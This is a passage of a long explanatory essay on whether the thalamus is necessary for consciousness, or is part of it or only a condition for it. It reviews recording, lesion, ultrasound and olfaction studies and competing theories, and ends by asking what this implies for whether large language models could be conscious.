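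If a cortex without a thalamus gave a meaningful answer, that would show that the thalamus is not necessary for experience. If the cortex fell into slow waves instead, it might just lack excitation, which researchers could try to supply artificially. The best evidence that the thalamus is necessary would be a cortex that stayed in a waking rhythm and could still produce movements, but showed no sign of experience however researchers tried to communicate with it.

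No one could ethically do this to a healthy person. A less drastic experiment might start with a hemisphere that surgeons had already disconnected. Its blood supply is intact, so a drug that activates noradrenaline receptors could reach it and might restore some waking activity without a thalamus. But if the drug worked, it might create an island of awareness, with possibly painful experiences that no one could detect or relieve.

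## Conscious sight and smell

Studies of injuries and anesthetics test whether a person can be conscious at all without a working thalamus. A separate question is whether the thalamus helps determine what an awake person is conscious of. Someone watching a screen may see a faint flash but miss an identical one a few seconds later. She is awake and the same light enters her eyes both times, so a difference in her brain activity may be related to whether she sees the flash.

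Researchers have mostly looked for this difference in the cortex, because electrodes on the scalp pick up little activity from deeper structures. Zepeng Fang and colleagues recorded from inside the thalamus for *Human high-order thalamic nuclei gate conscious perception* (*Science*, 2025). They conclude in the abstract, which Neuroscience News reprints in *Key Brain Gateway to Conscious Perception Identified*, that some thalamic nuclei act as a gate for conscious perception.

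### Five patients and a faint pattern

The participants were five men with severe headaches that drugs had not relieved. They already had electrodes deep in their brains as part of their treatment. During the trials, a small striped patch called a grating appeared briefly to one side of the point they were looking at. Some gratings were easy to see, others were very faint, and on some trials nothing appeared (Dolan, 2025, *Neuroscientists identify key gatekeeper of human consciousness*). The men saw the faintest gratings about half the time. They answered by moving their eyes.

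The men made comparable eye movements whether or not they had seen a grating, because if they had moved their eyes only after seeing one, the recordings might have shown the planning of the movement. They also had to wait before answering. According to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026), they could not prepare their response during the delay.

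The electrodes reached the prefrontal cortex and the intralaminar, medial and ventral groups of thalamic nuclei. The intralaminar sites were in the parafascicular nucleus and the central medial nucleus, whose activity changed early under propofol in Baker's rats. The medial sites were in the inner part of the mediodorsal nucleus, a higher-order nucleus. The ventral nuclei include relays for touch and movement.

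All the recorded nuclei responded differently to seen and missed gratings, beginning as early as 200 milliseconds after the grating appeared. The difference appeared earlier and was larger in the intralaminar and medial nuclei than in the ventral nuclei or the prefrontal cortex. When the men saw a grating, slow rhythms of 2 to 8 Hz in the thalamus and prefrontal cortex briefly synchronized. The strength of faster activity in the prefrontal cortex also varied with the phase of the slow thalamic rhythm (the point in its cycle). This coupling was strongest with the lateral prefrontal cortex, and the influence seemed to run from the thalamus to the cortex.

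The researchers also trained a computer to classify trials from the activity in these nuclei and the lateral prefrontal cortex. It distinguished seen gratings from missed ones better than it identified the grating's contrast, the direction of the eye movement or how quickly the men responded. The signal therefore seems to be more than a by-product of contrast or movement. *Human intralaminar and medial thalamic nuclei transiently gate conscious perception*, a preprint of the paper, went further and attributed a "decisive" role to these nuclei "rather than the commonly believed PFC [prefrontal cortex]".

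### Attention, alertness and report

In Scientific American's *Scientists Identify a Brain Structure That Filters Consciousness*, Liad Mudrik, a neuroscientist at Tel Aviv University, praised the experiment but questioned whether it had measured experience. The thalamic signal might instead reflect attention to the grating, and people can attend to a stimulus without consciously perceiving it.

Alertness raises a similar problem. Suppose a patient is shown 100 identical gratings, 50 while he is alert and 50 while his mind is wandering. He sees 35 when alert and only 15 when his mind is wandering. He was therefore alert on 70 percent of the trials when he saw the grating and on 30 percent of those when he missed it. Any thalamic activity that tracks alertness would also seem to track seeing.

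There is some evidence that this matters. Dolan reports that on trials when the men went on to see the grating, activity in the intralaminar and medial nuclei was already more synchronized before it appeared. *Rhythmic interactions between the mediodorsal thalamus and prefrontal cortex* had similarly reported that in six other patients, the phase of ongoing slow rhythms in both regions predicted how well they would detect a visual stimulus. In *Targeting central thalamus with transcranial ultrasound reduces arousal in healthy volunteers* (2026), 27 people responded more slowly and had more lapses of attention when Hopkins, Cain and colleagues aimed ultrasound at their central thalamus. Ultrasound aimed at the pulvinar instead made people respond less often and more slowly to stimuli on the opposite side.

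A defender of the gate can reply that a steady difference in alertness would not begin 200 milliseconds after the grating appears, which is a good reason to doubt that alertness explains the whole signal. But alertness might also make the thalamus respond more strongly to each grating, even if that response did nothing to make the grating visible.

Reporting is harder to rule out than movement planning, which the delay and the matched eye movements control for. The men still had to decide whether they had seen a grating and remember their decision until they could answer. Stockart and colleagues, who include Mudrik, point out that the experiment had no condition in which the men saw gratings without having to report them.

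In an experiment with 29 patients, Stockart and colleagues trained a computer to recognize the cortical activity that accompanied reports of seeing a face. They then showed the patients brighter and dimmer faces without asking for a report. The computer could still distinguish the brighter faces from the dimmer ones using activity in the ventral visual cortex, which helps people recognize objects, but not using activity in the frontal or parietal cortex. Some of the frontal activity that accompanies seeing may therefore depend on having to report what is seen.

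The thalamic signal also needs to be tested without asking people to report what they saw. Kronemer, Aksen and colleagues come closest in *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* (2022). They used involuntary eye responses to infer what people had seen, and conclude that the cortical and subcortical networks of visual consciousness do not depend on report. However, their recordings from inside the thalamus came from a task that required reports.

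Several of Fang's coauthors have since repeated their claim in a letter, *Neural mechanism of conscious perception for potential clinical applications* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). It calls the nuclei the true "gatekeepers" of conscious perception and suggests treatments based on the idea, but does not address these objections.

### Whether the visual cortex comes first

The thalamus's lead over the prefrontal cortex does not show that the process begins in the thalamus. Signals from the eyes reach the visual cortex well before the prefrontal cortex, and Fang's comparison did not include the visual cortex. Doctors chose the electrode positions for treatment, so the researchers could not add any there.

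The visual cortex may well have changed before the thalamus. Stockart and colleagues describe an experiment in which higher visual areas began to distinguish recognized pictures from unrecognized ones about 150 milliseconds after the pictures appeared. That is 50 milliseconds earlier than Fang's thalamic signal, but the two experiments used different pictures and tasks, so the gap may not mean much. However, Kronemer's team recorded from the thalamus and the scalp together and found a similar order. Their thalamic signal for seen faces began at about 250 milliseconds, after an early scalp signal associated with visual awareness and before a later one. Scalp electrodes mainly detect activity in the cortex, so at least part of the cortex had probably distinguished seen from missed faces before the thalamus did.

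An experiment in mice also leaves open whether the thalamus or the cortex becomes active first. In 2020, researchers used magnets to move single whiskers so slightly that the mice noticed only about half the movements. According to Scientific American, the cortical cells that became active when a mouse noticed a movement had fibers running down to the thalamus and other deep regions. The article presents this as support for Fang's findings. The result supports a role for the thalamus, but it also suggests that the cortex may activate the thalamus first.

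If so, the thalamus might only pass on a difference that arose in the visual cortex. The apparent flow from thalamus to prefrontal cortex can't rule this out, because a third region that excites the thalamus slightly before the prefrontal cortex can produce the same pattern. The prefrontal cortex does take part in some way. In *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex*, Fang, Dang and colleagues (2024) used a similar task with six patients and found that their prefrontal cortex responded more strongly to gratings they saw than to gratings they missed, whatever the contrast.

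### Evidence from touch, ultrasound and strokes

*Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings* (2025) extends Fang's result to touch. Researchers recorded from individual cells while awake patients were having brain surgery. The patients received faint vibrations on the palm and, after a delay, said whether they had noticed them. Cells in the thalamus and the subthalamic nucleus fired differently for vibrations that patients noticed and those they missed. The link between thalamic activity and detection is therefore not confined to sight or to men with chronic headaches, but it is still a correlation.

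Ultrasound can test whether activity in the thalamus affects conscious sight. In *Role of thalamus in human conscious perception revealed by low-intensity focused ultrasound* (2025), stimulating the front lower part of the thalamus made healthy people better at recognizing barely visible objects. The study measured sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell that an object is there, separate from how readily they say yes. The size of the improvement was related to the mix of core and matrix cells in the stimulated region.

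This is better evidence than Fang's that the thalamus influences what people see. But the region that had this effect when stimulated was not one of the two groups of nuclei that Fang's team singled out, and stimulating a region can't show that sight depends on it.

Paramedian strokes can destroy much of the mediodorsal and intralaminar nuclei on both sides, but people who wake after them are not typically blind. This makes it hard to believe that nothing becomes visible without passing this gate. Enough cells may survive to keep the gate working, or these nuclei may matter most for stimuli at the edge of visibility, which are the only ones that people sometimes see and sometimes miss in these experiments.

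### A sense without a relay

Smell seems to offer a simple argument that some conscious experiences don't need the thalamus. People are conscious of odors, even though odor signals, unlike those from the other senses, reach the cortex without first passing through the thalamus. Cells in the nose send the signals to the olfactory bulb, beneath the front of the brain, and the bulb sends them directly to the olfactory cortex.

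The conclusion doesn't follow, because the thalamus may contribute after the signals reach the olfactory cortex. *The role of the mediodorsal thalamic nucleus in human olfaction*, by Tham, Stevenson and Miller, describes two routes by which odor signals reach the neocortex, the six-layered cortex that covers most of the brain. One goes through the mediodorsal nucleus of the thalamus and the other bypasses it. According to *Post-Stroke Olfactory Dysfunction*, a recent review, the nucleus receives signals from the piriform cortex, part of the olfactory cortex, and exchanges signals with the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes.

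The route through the thalamus seems to matter for attention. *Functional Connectivity of the Chemosenses* reports that the mediodorsal nucleus influences the orbitofrontal cortex more strongly when people attend to an odor than when they attend to a sound. This doesn't show that people need the nucleus to smell the odor at all. Patients with thalamic damage provide a better test of that.

### What patients with thalamic damage can smell

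*Spared and Impaired Olfactory Abilities after Thalamic Lesions* (Sela, Sacher and colleagues, 2009) compared 17 patients who had damage on one side of the thalamus with healthy people of similar age. The patients were not significantly worse at detecting odors but were worse at identifying them. Those with damage on the right also found pleasant odors less pleasant.

Tham, Stevenson and Miller compared 14 controls with six patients whose damage included the mediodorsal nucleus. The patients performed normally on most general tests of smell, which covered acuity, discrimination, naming, memory and pleasantness. Sela's patients had damage in various parts of the thalamus, which may be why more of them had trouble naming odors.

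In *The impact of mediodorsal thalamic lesions on olfactory attention and flavor perception*, the same three researchers looked for subtler changes in four patients. The patients were worse than controls at attending to odors and more likely to experience an odor as a taste in the mouth, as most people do to some extent when the smell of food seems to be part of its flavor. They still experienced the odors, but located them differently.

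Patients may not notice such changes. In *Relationship Between Olfactory Disturbance After Acute Ischemic Stroke and Latent Thalamic Hypoperfusion*, Okamoto, Shiga and colleagues (2019) compared 19 stroke patients who had reduced blood flow in the thalamus, but no thalamic damage visible on MRI, with nine stroke patients whose thalamic blood flow was normal. The patients with reduced flow were worse at recognizing and identifying odors but were unaware of any problem. Their strokes were elsewhere in the brain and could have caused some of the difference.

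Results in animals are similar. *The olfactory thalamus*, a 2015 review, reports that rats and hamsters with damage to the mediodorsal nucleus can still detect odors, although the hamsters showed less interest in the smells of other hamsters. Rats that have lost the nucleus on both sides make few errors when detecting or distinguishing odors, but they make two to three times as many errors as other rats when the odor that signals a reward changes.

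An animal or a person could detect an odor unconsciously, but people who can say how pleasant an odor is are presumably conscious of it. The mediodorsal nucleus therefore seems to affect which odors people notice and how those odors smell to them, but people can probably experience odors without it.

### Why smelling might still require a thalamus

None of these patients had lost the whole thalamus. Sela's patients each had one undamaged half, and Tham's were awake and could cooperate with long tests, so enough of their arousal system was working. The results show that people can smell without a thalamic relay, and probably with a badly damaged mediodorsal nucleus, but not that they could smell if the entire thalamus stopped working.

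Odor signals might reach the cortex without a relay in the thalamus and still depend on the thalamus to keep the cortex in a state that supports experience. One possible mechanism comes from *dendritic integration theory*, in which thalamic nuclei affect how single cells in the cortex combine different streams of input. An odor signal could then reach a cortical cell directly but have little effect because the cell lacked the thalamic input it needed. This is only a possibility, and the rats that stayed awake after losing nearly all of the thalamus are evidence that the cortex can do without at least some of that input.

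Smell could help test whether consciousness requires the thalamus. Unlike most other sensory signals, odor signals would still reach the cortex of a rat without a thalamus, so an odor memory task would be a fairer test. Researchers could train rats to remember an odor for a few seconds and choose the matching one, then destroy the entire thalamus and retest the rats after they recovered. They would have to confirm separately that the task requires the cortex. If the rats could still do the task, their cortex would be using what they had smelled without any thalamus. If they failed, the cause might be a problem with attention or memory rather than a loss of consciousness. Comparing them with rats that had lost only the mediodorsal nucleus would be useful, because those rats might fail for the same reason.

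## Part of consciousness or a condition for it

If nobody could have any experience without a working thalamus, the thalamus might be either a constitutive part of consciousness or an enabling condition for it. A constitutive part is a component of whatever consciousness itself consists in, as flour is a component of a cake. An enabling condition has to be in place for consciousness to occur but isn't a component of it, like the hot oven a cake needs. Blood flow is an enabling condition, because people need it to stay conscious, yet experience doesn't consist in the movement of blood.

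A part of something doesn't have to be necessary for it either. A cake can be made with ground almonds instead of flour, but flour is still part of every cake that contains it. Similarly, if some people stay conscious after losing the thalamus, it could still be part of consciousness in everyone else. Studies of people and animals without a thalamus therefore cannot settle on their own whether it is part of consciousness or a condition for it.

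### What counts as a neural correlate

Most researchers use a definition from the philosopher David Chalmers. In *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?* (2000), he began with the idea that a neural correlate is a brain system whose state correlates directly with consciousness, and asked what that should require. Requiring the system's activity to be both necessary and sufficient would be too strict. If activity in either of two systems were enough for pain, neither would be necessary, but both would seem to be correlates of pain. Requiring only sufficiency would be too lax, because the state of the whole brain is sufficient for any experience a person has.

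Chalmers settled on minimal sufficiency. A system is a correlate of a conscious state if its activity is enough for that state and no smaller part of the system would be enough.

However, no small system is enough for consciousness in all circumstances. Some researchers had proposed the intralaminar nuclei as the correlate of being conscious. Chalmers points out that almost nobody would expect these nuclei to be conscious if a surgeon cut them out, put them in a jar and made them fire in the right way. He therefore distinguishes a total correlate, which includes everything needed for consciousness, from a core correlate, which includes only the processes that track consciousness while the rest of the brain works normally.

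Whether the thalamus is part of consciousness or a condition for it depends on what we count as "the rest of the brain". The cortex alone may be minimally sufficient if we assume it receives normal thalamic input. But if we assume the cortex is intact, the thalamus may look like the core, because its activity could determine whether the person is conscious.

Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”*, gives other reasons why Chalmers's definition may be unsatisfactory. One is that it allows several correlates of the same experience, while scientists usually look for one. For the thalamus, allowing several is arguably an advantage, since another structure might take over its role after an injury.

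### Background conditions

In a review of whether consciousness depends more on the front or the back of the cortex, Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017) distinguish parts of consciousness from conditions for it in a different way, using terms from earlier work with the neuroscientist Christof Koch. They define the "full" correlate of consciousness as all the correlates of particular contents, such as faces and colors, put together. They call anything that affects the full correlate without directly specifying a content a background condition.

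Blood flow and oxygen are background conditions in this sense. Boly and colleagues also include the brainstem's arousal systems and the thalamus's diffuse projections to the cortex, which they think probably affect consciousness only indirectly. They also exclude the sensory pathways from the correlate, because people can dream of or imagine a face without any signal from the eyes.

Under these definitions, the central thalamus almost has to be a background condition. Suppose a signal from its matrix cells determined whether a person saw a face or only processed it unconsciously. The same signal would do this for houses and melodies, so it would not specify any content, and we would have to classify it as a background condition, like oxygen. Yet many people would say that we had found the most important part of consciousness. Boly and colleagues may be right about the thalamus, but they need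 evidence as well as a definition.

### Contents or overall level

Their distinction suggests a test. The thalamus may be a part of consciousness if changing it changes particular contents, or a background condition if changing it only makes people more or less conscious overall.

Chalmers describes how Nikos Logothetis and colleagues tested the cortex in a similar way. They showed monkeys a different image in each eye. People shown images this way usually see one for a while and then the other, and the monkeys had learned to press bars to report what they saw. In the primary visual cortex, most cells responded to the images in front of the eyes, regardless of which one the monkey reported. In the inferior temporal cortex, which processes visual signals later, almost all the relevant cells followed the monkey's report. In similar recordings from the thalamus, cells in the pulvinar followed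 the monkeys' reports, but cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus did not.

The pulvinar is therefore a better candidate than the relay from the eyes, as are the nuclei that responded differently when Fang's patients saw or missed a faint grating. But the thalamus may only be receiving these differences from the cortex. Neske and Cardin concluded in *Higher-order thalamic input to cortex selectively conveys state information* that the input from higher-order nuclei mainly conveys information about the animal's state. If human brains work the same way, the pulvinar may affect how the cortex processes an image without conveying what the image contains.

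Even clear results would not settle whether the thalamus is part of consciousness or a condition for it. Closing your eyes changes particular contents of your experience, although your eyes are not part of consciousness. A process that contributes equally to every experience might be part of consciousness, just as a low note held throughout an organ piece is part of the music.

### Whether another input would do

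Another test is to replace the thalamus's input to the cortex with input from another source. If experience stayed the same, the thalamus would seem only to supply input that consciousness needs, rather than to be part of consciousness.

A crude substitute for the thalamus's normal activity can have much of the same effect. Stimulating the central lateral nucleus at 50 pulses a second roused anesthetized macaques and restored some of the communication between cortical areas. Whyte and colleagues describe this stimulation as imitating how the nucleus fires during waking. In awake macaques, 10 or 200 pulses a second produced a vacant state like an absence seizure.

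The pulse rate clearly mattered, but regular pulses carry no information about what a monkey is seeing or hearing. The cortex may therefore need excitation of the right strength and rhythm to wake up, but no specific information. We would expect this if the thalamus were a background condition for consciousness. However, the macaques still had a thalamus, and its natural signals may have resumed once the pulses had woken them.

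The same problem affects the experiments in which light on the cortex woke mice from a coma-like state, because the mice also had an intact thalamus. Mao, who ran those experiments, thinks it is unclear whether the thalamus is part of the neural correlate of consciousness.

A perfect substitute would not prove that the thalamus is only a supplier, because parts can have substitutes too. If a violinist falls ill and another plays her notes identically, the music doesn't change, but the first violinist's playing was still part of the concerts she gave. The experiment would show that consciousness doesn't require a thalamus made of living cells, but not whether the thalamus, or its replacement, was part of consciousness while it was working.

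### Mutual manipulability

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a general test for whether something is a component of a mechanism. It has to be inside the mechanism. Researchers also have to be able to change what the whole mechanism does by changing the component, and the reverse, which Craver calls mutual manipulability. For example, damaging a rat's hippocampus impairs its ability to learn a maze, and giving the rat a maze to learn changes activity in its hippocampus. The temperature of the room fails the test because the rat's learning does not change it, even though it may affect how well the rat learns.

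The thalamus seems to pass this test, since stimulating it can wake an animal and showing a person a picture changes its activity. But the cortex and thalamus are so closely coupled that both would pass even if only one were a component of consciousness. Stimulating the thalamus changes activity in the cortex within milliseconds, so any effect on experience could come entirely from the cortex. Similarly, showing someone a picture changes activity in the cortex, which then excites the thalamus.

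Blood flow is harder to classify because it passes both halves of the test. Stopping it ends experience, and changing what a person experiences changes blood flow in particular parts of the brain, which is why fMRI works. Craver's requirement that a component be inside the mechanism could exclude blood flow, but we would first have to know that it isn't part of the mechanism, which is the kind of question the test was meant to answer.

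A cleaner experiment would change the thalamus while somehow forcing every cell in the cortex to fire exactly as before. If the person's experience changed, consciousness could not consist solely in cortical activity. But people depend on the cortex to say what they are experiencing, so the person would give the same report whether or not her experience had changed.

Experiments alone are therefore unlikely to answer the question. Researchers also need a theory of what consciousness consists in, and the thalamus has very different roles in the leading theories.

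### The loop or the thalamus itself

In 1998 the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás and colleagues proposed that consciousness arises from loops between the thalamus and cortex. In their account, loops through the relay nuclei supply the contents of consciousness, and loops through the intralaminar nuclei bind them into a single experience. Both kinds of loop can produce rhythms of around 40 Hz. When signals from both reach cortical cells at the same moment, the content becomes part of the experience. Llinás also argued that the loops generate this activity by themselves and the senses only adjust it, which would explain why dreams can be as vivid as waking life.

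If Llinás is right, consciousness consists in the joint activity of the cortex and the thalamus, so neither alone is its location. But a 40 Hz rhythm can't be enough for consciousness, because such rhythms can persist in early non-REM sleep and under anesthesia. In Baker's rats, one grew stronger shortly before propofol abolished the righting reflex. Llinás's theory therefore has to rely on the precise timing of signals from the two kinds of loop, which is much harder to measure.

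*The thalamic dynamic core theory of conscious experience* (Ward, 2011) locates awareness in the thalamus itself. Ward proposes that the cortex does most of the computing and that awareness arises from synchronized activity in the dendrites of thalamic cells, which are the branches that receive signals. The reticular nucleus helps to synchronize this activity. One of his arguments is that people are conscious of the results of the brain's computations but not of the computations themselves. For instance, we recognize a friend's face without being aware of how we do it. This would make sense if the cortex did the computing and sent the results to the thalamus, but it would make just as much sense if the results went to another part of the cortex.

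### Coupling the two ends of a cortical cell

In *Dendritic integration theory*, Bachmann, Suzuki and Aru propose that consciousness requires large pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the cortex to combine sensory data with context, such as what the animal expects. Each cell receives sensory data through relay nuclei and lower cortical areas, on dendrites near its cell body. It receives context from higher cortical areas and the "non-specific" thalamus, on the branches of a long dendrite that reaches up to the surface of the cortex.

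Suzuki and Matthew Larkum tested this in mice by exciting the upper dendrites with light. In awake mice, the excitation traveled down the cell and made it fire rapidly. Under several anesthetics, it no longer reached the cell body. They produced the same disconnection in awake mice by silencing a higher-order thalamic nucleus with muscimol, and also by blocking the receptors through which the thalamus acts on these cells. The thalamus therefore seems to control whether the upper part of the cell can influence the lower part.

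This could explain how anesthetics remove consciousness while leaving many cortical cells able to respond to sensory input. It would also give the thalamus a role in both the level and the contents of consciousness. Bachmann, Suzuki and Aru argue that a content becomes conscious only when the layer 5 cells that carry it send signals to the non-specific thalamus and receive signals back. They therefore reject the idea that the thalamus is merely an enabling factor.

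Bachmann, Suzuki and Aru also cite experiments that connect the upper dendrites with perception. In rats, the dendrites responded four times as strongly to a puff of air on a hind leg in quiet waking as under anesthesia. When the awake rats moved the leg, the response was 14 times as strong. In other experiments, mice learned to lick when they felt a faint touch on a whisker. When researchers boosted activity in the upper dendrites, the mice sometimes licked without being touched. They interpret this as an illusory touch. But layer 5 cells also send signals to the brainstem and the basal ganglia, which control movement, so the stimulation might have triggered licking without any illusion.

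The evidence that the thalamus controls this coupling is good, but it does not by itself show that the thalamus is part of consciousness. Suzuki and Larkum's experiment measured whether a signal traveled down a cell and did not test whether the mice lost any experience. Drugs that block acetylcholine also weakened the coupling. If everything that controls the coupling is part of consciousness, then acetylcholine is too, although most researchers consider it a background condition. A defender of the theory can reply that the thalamus, unlike a general supply of acetylcholine, belongs to a loop that carries signals about particular contents.

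That reply depends on whether the thalamus couples cells across the whole awake cortex at once or can select particular groups of cells, which Bachmann, Suzuki and Aru leave open. If it couples them all, the thalamus looks more like a general condition for experience. If it can select a few cells that carry one content, it would help to determine what the animal experiences.

### A central place in the network

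Whyte and colleagues also give the thalamus a role in both the state and the contents of consciousness, but they assign different functions to its two main cell types. Matrix cells help keep the cortex awake and set how strong a stimulus must be for a person to perceive it. Core cells help maintain contents once they arise.

They also suggest how the thalamus might produce three general features of experience. The first is unity. Because signals from many cortical cells converge on fewer thalamic cells, the thalamus has to compress them. It can then send the same summary to many cortical areas.

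The second feature is that we experience different things as distinct. Whyte and colleagues suggest that the reticular nucleus adjusts each signal relative to the activity around it, roughly as if dividing it by the total. Signals with strengths of 80 and 20 would become 0.8 and 0.2. If both doubled, the results would stay the same, so a change in overall activity would not alter the difference between them. The third feature is continuity, which they attribute to activity that keeps circulating through the loops.

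These proposed mechanisms could all be correct even if the thalamus is not part of consciousness. Whyte and colleagues conclude that the thalamus has a "central topological role" (an important position in the network of connections) among the structures "controlling conscious experience". But a structure could control experience without being part of it, just as a thermostat controls a room's temperature without being part of the heat. The compressed summary might be part of the experience, or the experience might occur only when the summary reaches the cortex.

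### The cortex as the substrate

Boly and colleagues think experience occurs in the cortex, most likely toward the back. Damage there can remove particular contents of experience. People with damage to one area on the right side of the brain can't recognize faces, and damage elsewhere can take away the experience of color. Electrically stimulating the back of the cortex can produce flashes of light, feelings of touch or the impression that something is moving. Stimulating most of the frontal cortex rarely has such specific effects.

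This is good evidence that parts of the cortex determine what people experience. It is weaker evidence that the cortex can produce experience by itself, because the patients all had a thalamus. Llinás and Bachmann both agree that contents depend on the cortex, so the evidence doesn't count against their theories. (Merker, by contrast, would deny that even the cortex is essential.)

Boly and colleagues also have to explain why diffuse thalamic input is more like oxygen than like the connections between cortical areas, which they count as part of the substrate. They could answer that the cortical connections specify contents and the diffuse input doesn't. This answer is reasonable for arousal signals that affect the whole cortex equally, but less convincing for higher-order nuclei such as the pulvinar, whose cells exchange signals with particular cortical areas.

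### Computing what belongs

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory defines what is part of consciousness by cause and effect. Its measure, Φ (phi), is how much a set of elements, such as cells, constrains its own past and future states as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. According to the theory, the set with the highest Φ among overlapping sets is conscious, and anything outside it is not part of that consciousness, however strongly it affects the set.

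The thalamus therefore belongs to the main conscious set if including it gives a higher Φ than leaving it out. Having many connections with the cortex is not enough. In 2004 Tononi simulated small networks and found that signals could leave the main set and return to it through a loop whose elements stayed outside it. The thalamus might be connected to the cortex in this way, or only some of its nuclei might belong to the set.

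The theory gives the question a precise meaning but does not yet provide an answer, because nobody can do this calculation for a brain. Ten elements can form 1,023 sets, and 300 elements can form about 2 × 10^90. For every set, a researcher would also have to compare many ways of dividing it into parts. The PCI score is easier to obtain, but it measures the complexity of the cortex's response and doesn't identify which cells belong to the conscious set.

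### Replacing the thalamus with a device

Suppose surgeons replace a woman's thalamus with a device and connect it to every fiber that used to enter or leave the thalamus. She then listens to a song. In responsive mode, the device receives signals from her cortex and sends back exactly what her thalamus would have sent. In playback mode, it plays a recording whatever signals her cortex sends, and the recording happens to match what her thalamus would have sent at each moment. In reality the recording would soon drift out of step, but we can suppose it doesn't.

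Either way, the device gives her cortex the same input a thalamus would have, so her cortex behaves the same way and she says she hears the song. The table lists the verdicts that seem to follow from each position.

| Position | Responsive mode | Playback mode |
|---|---|---|
| Llinás | Conscious, if a device can complete the loop | Not conscious, because there is no loop |
| Ward | Not conscious, unless the device reproduces activity inside the thalamus | Not conscious, with the same exception |
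| *Dendritic integration theory* | Conscious, if a device can complete the loop | Probably not conscious, although the cells are still coupled |
| Whyte and colleagues | Probably conscious | Unclear |
| Boly and colleagues | Conscious | Conscious |
| Integrated information theory | Conscious, but her experience may differ if the thalamus had belonged to the conscious set | Same as in responsive mode |

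Playback mode best distinguishes the theories. If experience depends only on what the cortex does, the woman experiences the song just as well with a recording as with a thalamus. If it depends on a continuing exchange between cortex and thalamus, she doesn't experience the song, even though her cortex behaves as if she did. Under integrated information theory, her cortex would probably still form a conscious set without the thalamus. But the cause-and-effect relations within that set might be different, in which case her experience would differ too.

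We cannot use her report to decide who is right, because she says the same thing in both modes. Anyone who thinks she hears nothing in playback mode has to accept that she is sincerely mistaken about her own experience. That is possible, but Llinás, Ward and Bachmann all rely on people's reports of when they are conscious and what they perceive. If a person with a normally functioning cortex can be wrong about whether she is hearing a song, those reports become less reliable as evidence.

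A cruder device that sent the cortex only steady excitation, with no information about what other cortical areas were doing, would be more informative. If the woman became confused or unresponsive, that might be because she needed the thalamus's detailed signals to have experiences, or only because she needed them to think and speak. But if she could still describe the song, follow a conversation and remember both later, it would be hard to maintain that the exchange between thalamus and cortex had ever been part of her experience, and the thalamus would look much more like a condition for it.

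## What follows for conscious machines

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, have no thalamus or anything designed to resemble one. *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience* (Aru, Larkum and Shine, 2023) treats this as a reason to think that LLMs aren't conscious. Aru and Larkum helped develop dendritic integration theory, which gives the thalamus a central role in experience.

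Aru and colleagues give two other reasons. LLMs receive only text, which is a poor substitute for a body's contact with the world, and they are not living things that have to keep themselves alive. The point about text is now dated. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) point out in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* that AI systems have since acquired vision, memory and even forms of embodiment. But Aru and colleagues had expected richer inputs, and argued that more data would not be enough without an agent that has needs of its own.

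### The argument in steps

We can write the argument about the thalamus as three premises and a conclusion:

1. In mammals, consciousness depends on a thalamocortical system, in which the cortex and thalamus continually exchange signals.
2. Anything else that is conscious probably needs the same system or a counterpart to it.
3. Present LLMs have neither.
4. Therefore, present LLMs are probably not conscious.

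The evidence from anesthesia, strokes and lesions bears only on Premise 1, the premise about the thalamus. In that premise, "depends on" could mean either that the thalamus is part of consciousness or that it is a condition for it.

Aru and colleagues support premise 2 by pointing out that brains in living bodies are the only things we can be sure are conscious. That makes brains a sensible place to start, but it doesn't show which of their features matter for consciousness. Klatzmann and Doerig give the example of adding whole numbers, which people need neurons to do but calculators don't. Aru and colleagues deny that only a mammalian brain could be conscious, and they cite research on consciousness in insects, which have neither a thalamus nor a cortex.

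For premise 3, they describe an LLM as a stack of processing blocks, sometimes more than a hundred, that pass signals in one direction. It has no central hub like the thalamus and no arousal system. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the claim that LLMs lack key features of the thalamocortical system.

The conclusion concerns present systems, and Aru and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming software could never be conscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025), which Aru co-wrote, classifies 14 objections to consciousness in digital computers by how much each would rule out. It places Aru and colleagues' 2023 argument among those that identify serious practical obstacles without claiming that digital consciousness is impossible.

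### Three versions of the requirement

Premise 2 does not specify what would count as a counterpart to the thalamocortical system. The answer depends on what consciousness requires.

| Requirement | What a machine would need | What this excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The thalamus itself | Living thalamic tissue | All software, and all hardware without that tissue |
| What the thalamus does | Parts that coordinate distant processes, gate signals and sustain loops | Designs without such parts, but not software in principle |
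| Integration within the cortex | The same kind of integration, but no counterpart to the thalamus | Only some designs, or all software on ordinary computers, depending on what integration is |

The claim that consciousness requires the thalamus itself is the hardest to defend. It would mean that insects, which have no thalamus, could not be conscious however they behaved. Fuller's rats stayed awake with almost no thalamus. Nobody knows whether they were aware of anything, but their wakefulness makes it less likely that consciousness requires thalamic tissue.

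Consciousness more plausibly requires something the thalamus does. In *Dendritic integration theory*, for example, the thalamus controls whether a cortical cell can combine sensory input with context. A program can do something similar. Suppose an artificial unit receives a sensory signal of 3 and a context signal of 2. It multiplies them and outputs 6 when its gate is open, but ignores the context and outputs 3 when the gate is closed. A programmer could write this in a few lines and copy it across a large network.

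Hardly anyone would conclude that the resulting program was conscious. Either consciousness requires much more than this gate, or the program leaves out something important about real cells. Aru and colleagues suspect that simple models do leave something out. In real cells, the coupling depends on metabotropic receptors, which artificial neural networks don't usually include. Klatzmann and Doerig accept that experiments have linked dendritic integration to consciousness, but reply that nobody has shown that a machine couldn't reproduce its crucial features.

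LLMs may already do part of what the thalamocortical system does. They rely on an operation called self-attention, which adjusts the representation of each word according to the words around it, so that "bank" means one thing near "river" and another near "investment". LLMs run many copies of this operation, called heads, in parallel. In *Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits*, Granier and Senn (2025) propose that the brain could compute something similar, with each cortical area acting as one head and a higher-order thalamic nucleus adding up the results from several areas.

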